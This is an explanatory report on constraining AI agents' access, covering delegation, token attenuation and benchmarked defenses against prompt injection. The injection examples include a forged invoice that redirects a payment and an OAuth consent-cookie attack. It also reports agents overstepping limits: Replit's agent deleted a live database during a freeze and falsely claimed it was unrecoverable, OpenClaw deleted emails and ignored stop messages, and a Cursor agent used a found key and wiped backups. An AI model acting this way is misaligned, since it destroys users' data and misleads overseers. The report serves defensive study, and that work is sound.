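| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | Tools for searching mail, opening attachments, filing and paying, but none for sending or deleting mail |
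| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No payment until the agent has found and filed an invoice |
| Arguments | The details of the call | Search only the electrician's messages from the last 60 days; pay only the account on file, up to 500 euros |
| Data | What the tool returns to the model | The amount, due date and account number, without the rest of the attachment |
| Delegation | What the agent passes on | A second agent that reads the PDF gets that file and no access to the mailbox |

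The limit on data can stop a prompt injection before the model reads it. If the attachment tool returns only three fields, the model never receives the instruction in tiny type to forward twelve other invoices. But the account number could still be the attacker's, so the owner also needs the limit on arguments.

No single party is well placed to enforce all five. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off between knowing about the task and being able to enforce a limit. The harness has the owner's request for one invoice, but an agent may be able to bypass the harness's checks by calling a tool another way. Gmail controls the mailbox, but often receives only a valid token and a request for messages. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks at several points, so that the harness might restrict the search while the bank enforces the spending limit.

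### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Surapani and colleagues describe the same failure in an inbox of invoices. A user asks an agent only to summarise them, but one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles payments, without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service sends the money because it receives a valid credential and has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

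The compiler followed fixed rules, so its programmers could fix the rule that caused the damage, but a language model's choice depends on everything it has read, including the attacker's text. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that an attack that only produces harmful text in a chatbot without tools can, in a connected agent, become a command to read, write or send data. The expected damage therefore depends on how often the model obeys the attacker and what its credentials allow it to do.

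Better training makes a model less likely to obey an attacker's instructions. Only 0.09 per cent of Trajectory Labs' attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded, even without permission checks. But email costs little to send, and if the same rate held for mail, an attacker who sent one message to each of a million mailboxes read by agents would succeed about 900 times. What the attacker gained each time would depend on the agent's credentials.

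In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) want designers to assume that an attacker completely controls the model, and to ask what the model could still do. By this standard, they find that MCP's rules give some protection against stolen tokens but don't prevent confused deputies. They work for a company that sells access controls for agents, so they have a reason to emphasise such gaps, but they are right about this one because MCP's checks cover the token and not the reason for the call.

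An attacker can also exploit OAuth without misleading any model. Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers connect many agents to an outside service under one identity. When the owner approves one agent, the service may leave a cookie in her browser that records her consent for that identity. The attacker registers his own client with the MCP server and sends her a link. If she clicks it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives a code that he can exchange for access to her account. MCP requires such servers to ask for her consent separately for each client.

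### Narrower, shorter or tied to the task

Narrower scopes are the simplest remedy, and they work even when an attacker controls the model. Without a sending scope, the agent can't forward invoices through Gmail, although it might leak them through another tool. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* tested broad and narrow access on a few tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. With broad access, attacks succeeded 58 percentage points more often in one design and 33 in another. Usefulness hardly differed, but this is weak evidence that narrow access leaves an agent just as useful, because the test included only 96 runs of a small model and two of the tasks never succeeded.

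Short-lived access mainly helps against stolen tokens and forgotten connections. A token that expires tonight is useless to someone who finds it in a log next week. Short-lived access does little against prompt injection, because an agent that reads a malicious invoice can pay it within seconds, before its access expires.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines short-lived access with a check on each call. In its example policy for a bank, a payment needs a single-use token that lasts 30 seconds. Before issuing the token, software outside the model checks where the recipient's account number came from, and refuses if the number appears only in untrusted material, such as an email. This would block a payment redirected by the line in tiny type that changes the electrician's bank details. It would also prevent the agent from paying the first genuine invoice from any new supplier, unless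 the owner had already put the account number in her request or another trusted record.

Each refusal also lowers the agent's trust score $t$ by 30 per cent, so three in a row take it from 0.8 to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. By then, the software has revoked all of the agent's access and put it in a sandbox. A normal action raises the score to $t + 0.01(1 - t)$. The example policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, so if an agent's score were 0.8, one mistaken refusal would block payments until about 79 normal actions had restored it.

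Sharma and colleagues' alternative, PAuth, derives permission from the task. Each service receives the user's request and has a language model translate it into code. Fixed software then turns the code into rules for the calls the service should expect. For example, if Citi reports a balance of 400 dollars, Chase allows a payment of exactly 100 dollars to Citi. Chase asks the user if the agent tries to pay 101 dollars or a different recipient. Citi signs the balance so that the agent can't alter it.

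In tests, PAuth stopped all 634 calls that departed from the user's task. It allowed all 100 tasks when the instructions were complete. With the original wording, it allowed 71 and asked the user about the other 29, which left out a detail such as the new amount of a rent payment. This is still much less work for the user than approving every call, since 26 of the tasks needed at least five calls.

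"Pay the electrician's invoice" is one of the incomplete requests, because it doesn't include the amount or the account. The agent could read the invoice first and submit a complete request for the owner to approve. But if the invoice is forged, the request will contain the attacker's account number, and if the owner approves it, PAuth will ensure that the money goes to that account. Sharma and colleagues assume that users carefully review every task before submitting it, but Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of dangerous commands, which gives little reason to rely on that assumption.

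A more detailed confirmation message might help the owner catch a fraudulent payment. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the action, its details, the sources that influenced it, and alternatives such as editing or narrowing it. A message that reads "Allow this payment?" could instead read "Pay 480 euros to a new account. The account number comes from an email attachment and differs from the one you paid in March." The harness should use the payment records to check whether the account has changed, because a model following an attacker's instructions might leave that out.

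The remedies work best together. Routine payments could go through if the account matched a supplier list kept outside the mailbox, and the owner would have to confirm only new or changed accounts. If she received only a few confirmation requests a month, she would be more likely to read them.

### What the checks block by mistake

Evaluating such checks also has to include counting the legitimate work they block. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a gateway that compares each tool call with the user's request and a directory of known contacts. On AgentDojo, the gateway blocked 523 of 588 attacker goals (88.9 per cent) and allowed everything needed for 91 of the 97 user tasks.

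| Setting | Attacker goals blocked | User tasks still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 238 of 240 | 40 of 40 |
| Travel | 79 of 120 | 20 of 20 |
| Banking | 143 of 144 | 15 of 16 |
| Slack | 63 of 84 | 16 of 21 |

In five of the six blocked tasks, the agent had to invite someone to Slack whose email address appeared only on a web page. The gateway couldn't tell that address from an attacker's, just as AgentCap couldn't tell a new supplier's account number from a forged one. The sixth task was to change a scheduled payment, and the request used wording that the gateway's rules didn't cover.

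Many of the attacks the gateway missed used ordinary actions with harmful content. In the travel tasks, for example, an attacker might want the agent to post a hotel review. The gateway checks where information goes and whether the action fits the request, but not whether the review is honest.

The researchers replayed the correct calls for each task and attack without running a live model, so the results show what the rules allow but not how an agent would respond to a refusal. They left out 361 other combinations of task and attack that they couldn't replay.

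In another test, they varied the risk score above which the policy refuses a request:

| Threshold | Attacks blocked (of 1,093) | Legitimate requests refused (of 555) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

They chose a threshold of 75. At 50, the check would have blocked 187 more attacks but also refused 183 more legitimate requests. The test contained about twice as many attacks as legitimate requests, whereas attacks make up a far smaller share of requests in an office. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the lower threshold would lead the check to refuse nearly 2,000 more legitimate requests for each additional attack it blocked. Many users would then turn the check off.

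AgentCap did better in tests with live models. With GPT-5.4, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo or on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. Across the models and benchmarks, the share of user tasks that agents completed under attack stayed within 4.18 percentage points of the share without AgentCap. But Suresh and Gao ran each test only once, with policies they wrote for the benchmarks' tools. They acknowledge that AgentCap can't make up for a policy that treats the wrong source as trusted or allows too much.

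### Bad decisions within reach

Even a check that blocks every forbidden tool call leaves the agent free to misuse the permitted ones. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into rules for each call. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded 46.5 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent based on Gemma, and never with the rules in place. But the benchmark's score didn't count some of the harm. Injected payments still went to payees the user already knew, because the rules allowed them. In a travel task, an agent based on Llama emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address she had named in her request, which the written policy didn't forbid either.

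Actions that are each permitted can also do harm in combination. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to email the file's contents. Checking each call separately would miss that violation. AgentCap's policies can forbid an agent to hold certain permissions at the same time, but the owner's agent may need both, for example to read a contract and then write to the supplier about it.

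Employers rely on more than access rights to limit what employees do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* points out that an employee may hold back from something she has permission to do because it seems inappropriate or could get her fired. A bookkeeper with access to the firm's account might call the electrician about an unusually high bill before paying it. An agent might do the same, but its credentials don't require it to, and it doesn't risk being fired if it doesn't call.

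Permissions can limit the worst case. If the agent's credential allows three payments a day of up to 500 euros each, all to known suppliers, the owner can't lose more than 1,500 euros a day through it, whoever controls the model. Within that limit, the agent can still pay the same bill twice or pay the plumber instead of the electrician. Preventing such mistakes takes a more reliable model, or a person who knows, for instance, that the electrician hasn't finished the job.

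## When one agent hands work to another

An agent with a large task often acts as an orchestrator, splitting the task up and giving the parts to sub-agents. Each sub-agent needs some access to do its part, and the easiest way to provide it is to pass on the orchestrator's credential. Every sub-agent can then do everything that credential allows, even though the user gave it to one agent for the whole task.

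Common software for building agents does little to prevent this. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of them restricts a sub-agent's access by default. They ran a test in LangGraph but only inspected the code of the other two. None of the three is presented as an access control system, so developers have to add the limits themselves. The Model Context Protocol's rules also don't require access to shrink when one agent hands work to another.

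### Authority can only shrink

The basic rule for such handoffs is attenuation: each delegate's authority must be a subset of its delegator's. Number the parties from the user (0) through the orchestrator (1) to the last sub-agent ($n$), and let $A_i$ be the set of actions that party $i$ can take. Then

$$A_n \subseteq A_{n-1} \subseteq \dots \subseteq A_1 \subseteq A_0$$

The symbol $\subseteq$ means that every action in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. If the user hasn't allowed the orchestrator to delete mail, no sub-agent below it can delete mail either.

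The rule allows two neighbouring sets to be equal, so an orchestrator that passes on everything it has still complies. Least privilege needs a second limit, based on what the sub-agent's job requires. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines the two:

$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th party, $S(p_i)$ is its scope, and $S_{\text{role}}(p_i)$ is the scope its role calls for. A scope lists permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, along with forbidden combinations of actions. The symbol $\sqcap$ keeps only the permissions in both scopes, but every prohibition in either. If the orchestrator may read and send mail, and the sub-agent's role covers reading mail and deleting files, the sub-agent may only read mail. Software outside the model computes the combined scope, so a prompt injection can't make the orchestrator grant permissions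 it doesn't have.

### Three valid grants, one overspent budget

Suppose the owner of the small firm lets her agent spend 500 dollars on a staff outing. The agent uses three sub-agents, for transport, a room and food, and allows each to spend up to 200 dollars. Each grant satisfies attenuation, since 200 is less than 500, but together the sub-agents can spend 600 dollars. If transport costs 180 dollars, the room 170 and the food 190, each payment is within its limit, but the owner pays 540 dollars, 40 more than she allowed.

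Attenuation misses this because it compares each sub-agent with its delegator and never with the other sub-agents. The missing condition is

$$s_1 + s_2 + s_3 \leq B$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the amounts the three have spent and $B$ is the owner's budget of 500.

The orchestrator could guarantee this by handing out fixed shares of 200, 200 and 100. Nobody would have to track the total, but the food agent could spend only 100 dollars even though the other two had left 50 unspent. With a shared running total, it could spend the remaining 150, but the payment service would still refuse its order for 190. The service has to count each payment before it considers the next. Otherwise, two sub-agents could both find 150 dollars left and each spend 100.

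In Muruaga's design, the budget an agent has already used when it delegates also counts toward the sub-agent's limit. The accompanying proof covers only a single chain of agents, so when three work in parallel, the software must also count the other two agents' use toward each one's limit.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested what happens when nothing enforces a shared limit. In their simulated company, five customer service agents could each pay a customer up to $20 without approval. The employee handbook capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter. A simulated customer asked one agent after another for compensation and didn't volunteer what the others had paid.

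In 47 of 60 runs, the agents exceeded the cap with payments that were each within the 20-dollar limit. In one run, payments of 15, 20 and 5 dollars had already reached the cap. The billing agent looked up the total and paid another 10, and the next agent saw that the total was 50 and paid 15 more. In 69 per cent of the runs that exceeded the cap, the agent that did so already had the earlier total, but only 12.5 per cent had searched the policy that contained the cap. The test also pressured the agents to pay, because checking used scarce time and higher payments raised their customer satisfaction scores.

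The fix made the payment tool add up all the agents' payments and refuse any that would exceed the cap. In 20 new runs, no customer received more than 40 dollars. All 20 used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the cap in only two of its six original runs. The fix should still work with any model, because the payment tool does the sum.

In the new runs, after the finance agent had rejected a request for compensation, another agent sometimes paid it under its own authority to approve small amounts. The total stayed below the cap, but the rejection had no effect. Agents that share a budget may therefore also need to share a record of refused requests.

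### How authority travels down the chain

Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, records whom an agent is acting for. The orchestrator sends its token to the authorization server and receives a new one for the sub-agent. The new token names the user and the agent now acting for her, and can list the earlier agents in the chain. When the food agent tries to pay, the bank can see that it is working for the orchestrator, which is working for the user.

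Muruaga points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't reduce the access passed along it. The server may issue a token with less access, but the standard doesn't define how much the access should shrink at each handoff. Ibrahim and Li add that a long chain needs several nested tokens whose contents are fixed. They would instead have the service consult a live record of who has delegated what to whom. The service could then check conditions at the time of each request, for example that an agent reads an employee's mail only inside the company's network.

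Macaroons and Biscuits are tokens that take another approach. Any holder can add restrictions to one, but nobody can remove them. A macaroon ends in a signature, a code that the service first computes with a secret key. To add a restriction $c_i$, a holder computes a new signature $\sigma_i$ from the previous one:

$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i)$$

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a message and is practically impossible to reverse. The orchestrator can add the restrictions "food suppliers only" and "up to 200 dollars", then give the food agent the final signature without the earlier ones. To remove a restriction, the food agent would need an earlier signature, which it can't work out from the one it has. The bank knows the secret key, so it can recompute the sequence of signatures and check every restriction.

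*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes tokens of this kind for agents. In its example, a token gives read-only access to one project folder on Google Drive. Each agent in the chain could narrow that access further before passing the token on.

An orchestrator can quickly restrict such a token without contacting the issuer, but the issuer may then not know who holds it. Token exchange lets the issuer refuse or record each handoff. Neither method prevents the overspending on the staff outing, because each of the three 200-dollar tokens is valid. However, if they all descend from the same original token, the bank could keep one running total for all three.

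Dantuluri and Sundi built a system that exchanges the token at every handoff for one that is narrower, short-lived and tied to the receiving agent's identity. They simulated 2,000 random chains in which an attacker took over a sub-agent. The sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions in the simulation with the orchestrator's credential, but only 1.5 on average with a token for its own task. The low average follows almost directly from the set-up, since the simulated tasks needed only that many actions. The test shows that the software enforces a narrow grant, but it provides little evidence of how easily anyone could define one for a real task.

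### A specialist with more access than the person asking

Attenuation assumes that a delegate gets its authority from its delegator. In a company, the second agent may have its own credentials, which can give it access to records that the person who made the request isn't allowed to see.

Ma and colleagues tested a scenario in which an employee with few permissions asks an assistant an ordinary planning question. The assistant can only search a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent in HR, finance or security that can read the full record. The employee never asks for private information, and there is no prompt injection. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information still reached the employee.

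In one case, an employee called Alex asked about a project's third-quarter budget. Alex was allowed to see six fields, including the project's owner and status. The finance agent returned four others as well, one of them a sealed bid of $2,437,910, and the assistant passed them on to Alex.

This is a confused deputy problem without an attacker. The researchers made the system vulnerable on purpose. They left the employee's permissions out of the handoff, instructed the specialist to trust the assistant and answer completely, and gave it a database tool that returned every field. The 78 per cent rate is therefore weak evidence of how often real companies leak data this way. It also varied by model, from one run in nine to all nine.

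More worryingly, the specialists never asked who the employee was or what she was allowed to see, although they could have. They used the channel for such questions in six runs, but only to ask about the business and only after reading the record. Escalation, in Safin and Balta's sense, therefore gave no protection here. The models' own discretion also did not match the company's rules. The HR agents never revealed a colleague's pay, but they disclosed performance ratings in 21 of 30 runs.

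After the repair, every handoff must include the employee's identity and the list of fields she may see, and software rejects any handoff without them. This applies Muruaga's rule to information, since the specialist may disclose only what both its role and the employee's permissions allow. In 20 new runs, no restricted information reached the employee.

The repair is less secure than that result suggests. Software checks the handoff, but the specialist still reads the full record and is only instructed to return the permitted fields. A database tool that withheld the other fields would be a firmer limit. The simulation has a setting for this, but it was off in the main test. The new runs also used a single model that wasn't among the ten in the original test, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

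The new runs also don't show that the repaired system is as useful as the original, because the researchers counted an answer as adequate if it contained at least one keyword from the task. In one run, the software rejected three incomplete handoffs, and the assistant answered from the public directory without any help from the specialist.

### Checking each action against the whole session

A harmful combination of permitted actions can also be spread along a chain, for example if one sub-agent reads a confidential contract and another emails the text to an outsider. Muruaga's software therefore keeps one history for the whole session and compares every new action with it. Before an action runs, it must pass six checks:

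| Check | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent is a verified member of this chain |
| Scope | The action is within the agent's narrowed scope and the remaining budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination |
| Context | The request belongs to this task and the current version of the policy |
| Approval | A high-risk action has a single-use approval for exactly that action |
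| Evidence | The software can record the action in a log |
| Intent | The action fits the task declared at the start |

Muruaga evaluated the design on 3,154 test instances. The two AgentDojo sets overlap, so there are fewer distinct cases than that.

| Test | Instances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted chains of two to eight handoffs | 99 | All came out as intended |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Blocked all 544 data thefts; 308 of 510 other harmful actions got through |
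| Agent Security Bench | 400 | Blocked 340 attacks; 60 got through |
| AgentDojo with a compromised model | 609 | 18 attacks succeeded |
| AgentDojo, for usefulness | 949 | Agents completed fewer tasks |
| Muruaga's own attacks and legitimate variants | 43 | Blocked 23 of 24 attacks |

For the test with a compromised model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. The checks cut the success rate of attempts to steal data or money from between 75 and 100 per cent, depending on the setting, to zero. They also cut it from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent for attacks that delete things, and from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent for attacks that alter things, such as adding a false calendar event.

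Most of the attacks that got through were single actions of a type the task allowed. The software checks what kind of action an agent takes, but not details such as the amount. If the food agent may make payments, these checks won't detect that it is paying for 200 lunches instead of 20.

The protection also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9 per cent of the attempted data thefts in InjecAgent succeeded. Only one of Muruaga's own attacks worked. It read a file in one session and sent it in the next, after the history had reset.

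Muruaga gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordinary tasks with attacks planted in the material. The share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person supplied the approvals. In the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8 per cent to 50.0 per cent without approvals and to 58.8 per cent with them. A company that runs agents overnight, with nobody to approve their actions, should expect a drop closer to the larger one. Because the approvals were simulated, the test doesn't show whether a real person would have read the requests.

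Only the 99 scripted scenarios, about 3 per cent of the total, were designed to test chains of agents, and Muruaga wrote them. The public benchmarks mostly test one agent with several tools. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that forbidden combinations can stop data theft within a session, but for long chains the support comes mainly from Muruaga's proofs.

### When a chain should stop and ask

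Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind would vary permissions with the stakes. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent could have standing permissions based on, say, its safety certificates or reputation. In fields such as healthcare, it would get "just-in-time" access, which starts when the agent needs it and ends with the task. Where appropriate, a person or a third party would have to approve the access first. If an agent began to behave suspiciously, the system would cancel access tokens along the whole chain of delegation.

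Another suggestion is to give agents separate permissions for passing their access on to other agents. An agent may be good at booking rooms but bad at judging whether another agent can be trusted with a payment card. Such an agent could be required to ask an outside checker before it delegates.

In a long chain of agents, each may carry out its instructions without questioning them, so a small misunderstanding at the start can spread. Tomašev and colleagues propose points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask the owner for fresh authority. The first option only helps if a company is responsible for the agent and can pay for the damage. The second lets the owner reconsider when the work has moved beyond what she had in mind.

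This is all a proposal, with no reported experiment. To limit approval fatigue, the system would demand more attention only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Even then, approval may be weak protection, because a request from a sub-agent's sub-agent would probably be harder to judge than the single commands that Anthropic's testers approved with little scrutiny. It would help if the request showed which agent had asked for what, and how much of the budget was left.

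### Is the whole chain still semi-autonomous?

Suppose the owner approves her agent's plan for the outing and hears nothing more until the bookings are made. Whether the chain of agents is still semi-autonomous depends on what the plan specified. If it named the three suppliers and the amounts, and the payment service accepts no others, the sub-agents only carry out her decisions. The chain is then semi-autonomous, like the missile in the Pentagon's directive, whose target an operator has chosen.

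If the owner approved only "a staff outing for up to 500 dollars", the agents choose the date, the caterer and the room. As with the invoice agent that worked overnight, the chain is still semi-autonomous by Lewis's definition, but she is out of the loop on Liu and colleagues' scale.

Feng and colleagues' scale could make such a chain look more closely supervised than it is, because it allows an agent's "user" to be another agent. The food agent could count as level 4 if it asks the orchestrator to approve each payment. A seller could then truthfully advertise that every sub-agent needs approval, even though no person sees the requests.

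Calling this second plan "semi-autonomous" is misleading without an explanation. The owner has decided the purpose and the maximum cost, and the agents decide everything else. Nothing enforces the maximum unless the payment service keeps the running total.

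## Two incidents in which the limit was only an instruction: Replit and OpenClaw

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted an app's live database, although the man building the app had told it to change nothing without permission. In February 2026, a personal agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails, although its user had told it to confirm before acting. Both users believed their agent would ask first, but only their instructions required it to, and each agent had enough access to delete the data without approval.

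### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

Jason Lemkin, an investor, founded SaaStr, a community for people who run online software businesses. He was building an app for it by "vibe coding", which means describing software in ordinary language and letting an agent write it. The Stack reports that Replit's agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models.

Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", so he expected the agent to leave the app alone until he said otherwise. His exact words are uncertain, because he didn't publish all his prompts or the full sequence of events. He has often said that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but accounts differ on what the warnings were about. SaaStr connects them to the freeze, while in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), his remark about them follows a complaint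 that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

Lemkin also believed that the version of the app he was testing had its own database, but, as SaaStr explains, it shared one with the live data, and the agent had direct access to it. When people asked why he had let an agent touch live data, he replied, "I didn't give it permission or ever know it had permission" (quoted in JikGuard's *Bad vibes*, 2025). The agent's authority came from the product's design, and he had never made a decision about it.

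Lemkin announced the deletion on 18 July, around the ninth day of the project. The database had held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. He found out about the command only after it had run, so he had no chance to stop it.

### What the agent wrote about itself

Many retellings rely on the agent's own confession, which PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reproduces. A language model writes such a confession the way it writes everything else, by producing a plausible reply to the conversation so far. It may have a record of the commands it ran, but it has no comparable record of why. Some of its statements can be compared with other evidence:

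| What the agent wrote | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It deleted the production database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this |
| It acted during a freeze and without permission | Lemkin's account agrees |
| It first saw database queries come back empty | Unconfirmed; if true, something may already have been wrong |
| It "panicked" | Nobody can check this |
| It destroyed months of work | The app was about nine days old, though collecting the records may have taken months |
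| Nobody could undo the deletion | False; Lemkin restored the data |

The last statement could have done the most harm. Lemkin at first believed he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier version, but by 19 July he had tried it and it worked. He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad attributed the error to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documents. The Stack is less sympathetic to Lemkin and points out that Replit's introductory guide described the rollback feature.

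According to the guide, a rollback covered the whole development environment, including database changes. The live records were in the same database, so the design that exposed them to the agent probably also let the rollback restore them. A later SaaStr article, *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, describes thousands of entries as "Gone", which conflicts with SaaStr's earlier account and Lemkin's posts at the time.

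### What Replit changed

Within days, Masad announced separate development and production databases, easier restoration, documentation access for the agent, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Even with the planning mode, a user still had no way to enforce a freeze while the agent was building. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that the agent had broken another freeze seconds after he complained about the first.

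Replit limited the damage the agent could do by separating the development and production databases. According to Replit, the agent can no longer modify the production database and can read its data only through a read-only copy. If the agent changes the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, the change reaches the production database only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

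Today, an agent that ignores a freeze can still damage the code and test data. It could also help cause the loss of live data if the user approves a harmful change without understanding it. For example, if the agent renames a database column, the user must confirm when publishing that the change is a rename, or Replit deletes the column's data.

### OpenClaw: an instruction that disappeared

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct by instant message. Summer Yue, who leads safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran it on a Mac mini and gave it access to her email. According to PoweredbyAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026), she asked it to check her overfull inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. She had also told it to confirm before acting.

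She had some reason to expect that it would, since the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But the agent's access allowed it to delete mail, and nothing outside the model required her approval before a deletion.

Dataconomy reports that the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, which removed her constraint. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out "confirm before acting", the model continues the task without that instruction. Anthropic warns Claude Code users about the same risk.

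This explanation seems to rest on Yue's own account, but it fits the way these agents work and explains why the earlier trial misled her. A small test inbox might never fill the model's context, so weeks of success showed that the agent asked while the instruction was still in its context, but couldn't show what it would do after compaction.

Yue noticed the deletions as they happened and messaged the agent from her phone, telling it to stop. Krebs on Security (2026) describes her screenshots of these messages. The agent carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini to halt it. A stop message is another instruction, and it works only if the harness passes it to the model in time and the model complies, or if the harness itself ends the loop. Stopping the program on the computer doesn't depend on the model, but Yue had to get to the computer first.

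Dataconomy reports that the agent deleted over 200 emails, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds, while Gizmodo writes that it deleted her entire inbox. The lower figures fit better with her having stopped it partway.

The two instructions seem to have failed in different ways. OpenClaw's model probably no longer had Yue's instruction, so better obedience would not have helped. Replit's agent could quote the ban on changes when Lemkin questioned it afterwards, which suggests that it still had the ban when it made the changes, although Lemkin may have repeated the ban in the meantime.

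### Would another safeguard have prevented the loss?

| Safeguard | Replit | OpenClaw | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Yes | Yes | The user has to make the changes, or grant more access later |
| Separate test and live systems | Yes, for the live records | No, because the task concerned her real mail | More work to keep the two in step |
| Recoverable deletion | No, but it made the loss temporary | No, but she could have restored the mail | Time, storage, and sometimes the loss of newer data |
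| Enforced approval | Only if Lemkin understood the command | Probably | Someone has to be present and pay attention |

Read-only access would have inconvenienced Yue very little, because the agent could still have suggested what to delete. She could then have deleted the messages herself, or given the agent more access after reading its list. Read-only access would not have inconvenienced Lemkin during the freeze, when he wanted no changes. At any other time it would have stopped the agent from building the app, because the test version used the same database as the live one. Replit therefore had to separate the databases before it could make the live one read-only.

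Some of Replit's users found the separation a nuisance. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user accepts the reasons for it but calls it "a little annoying" in an app under active development. Another suggests connecting the live app to the development database, and a third describes having the agent write a script that pushes development data into production. Either workaround would restore some or all of the agent's power over live data, so even an enforced limit depends on whether the people who can remove it think it is worth the inconvenience.

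Separation would not have protected Yue, because an agent can't tidy a real inbox without access to it. Her separate test inbox kept her real mail safe only during the trial.

Recoverable deletion suits her case better. A mail service could move anything the agent deletes to the trash and prevent the trash from being emptied for 30 days. Some of Gmail's narrower scopes already rule out immediate permanent deletion. She would still have had to sort through a few hundred restored messages, and sensitive mail that she wanted gone would have stayed on the server for a month.

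Undoing damage to a database is more complicated. If an agent wipes a shop's orders at noon and the owner restores the version from nine o'clock, she loses every order placed since nine. Replit's *Production Databases* describes a way to restore the database to a chosen moment, so she loses few orders if she knows when the damage happened. But according to Replit, the ordinary rollback button, which returns the code to an earlier version, leaves the database unchanged by default and never restores the production database. A user who removes a whole production database has seven days to ask for it back. None of these methods can undo a leak, a payment or an email the agent has sent.

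Both users thought they had enforced approval. If the harness had held every deletion for approval, compaction wouldn't have mattered, because the rule would have been in the program's code rather than in the conversation. Yue could have approved one list of messages instead of answering 200 separate requests. She would probably have caught an unwanted deletion, since anyone can tell whether to delete a message from their bank.

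Lemkin would have had a harder decision. According to the agent's messages, a function dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones, and such a command may look like routine maintenance to someone who doesn't write code. Even the professional testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands. Limiting the agent's access would have been much safer than asking him to approve the command.

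### Semi-autonomous only while it obeys

An agent told to ask for approval is semi-autonomous only as long as it follows that instruction. Lemkin's and Yue's agents each left certain decisions to a person until the deletions. Each agent already had the access it needed to delete, so it became more autonomous as soon as it stopped asking, without anyone changing a setting or granting new access.

How long an instruction holds depends partly on how often someone relies on it. Suppose an agent fails to ask with probability $q$ each time it should, and the failures are independent. Over $n$ such occasions, the chance of at least one unapproved action is

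$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If an agent fails to ask once in every 1,000 occasions on average ($q = 0.001$, an invented figure), it has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 occasions. Compaction makes this worse because the failures are no longer independent. Once the summary has lost the instruction, the agent may fail to ask every time after that.

An instruction is still worth giving, because it is easy to give and can express wishes that no permission system could, such as "leave anything from my daughter". But the user should choose the agent's access as if the agent might ignore the instruction, and should test the agent under the conditions of real use.

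### Later incidents

Several later cases complicate the remedies. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent found a key in the company's code during a routine task, used it to reach the database, and deleted the backups as well. The agent could therefore use any credential it found, whether or not anyone had meant to give it that access, and backups protect against such an agent only if it can't delete them.

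Separate test and live systems aren't enough either if the agent can write to both. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

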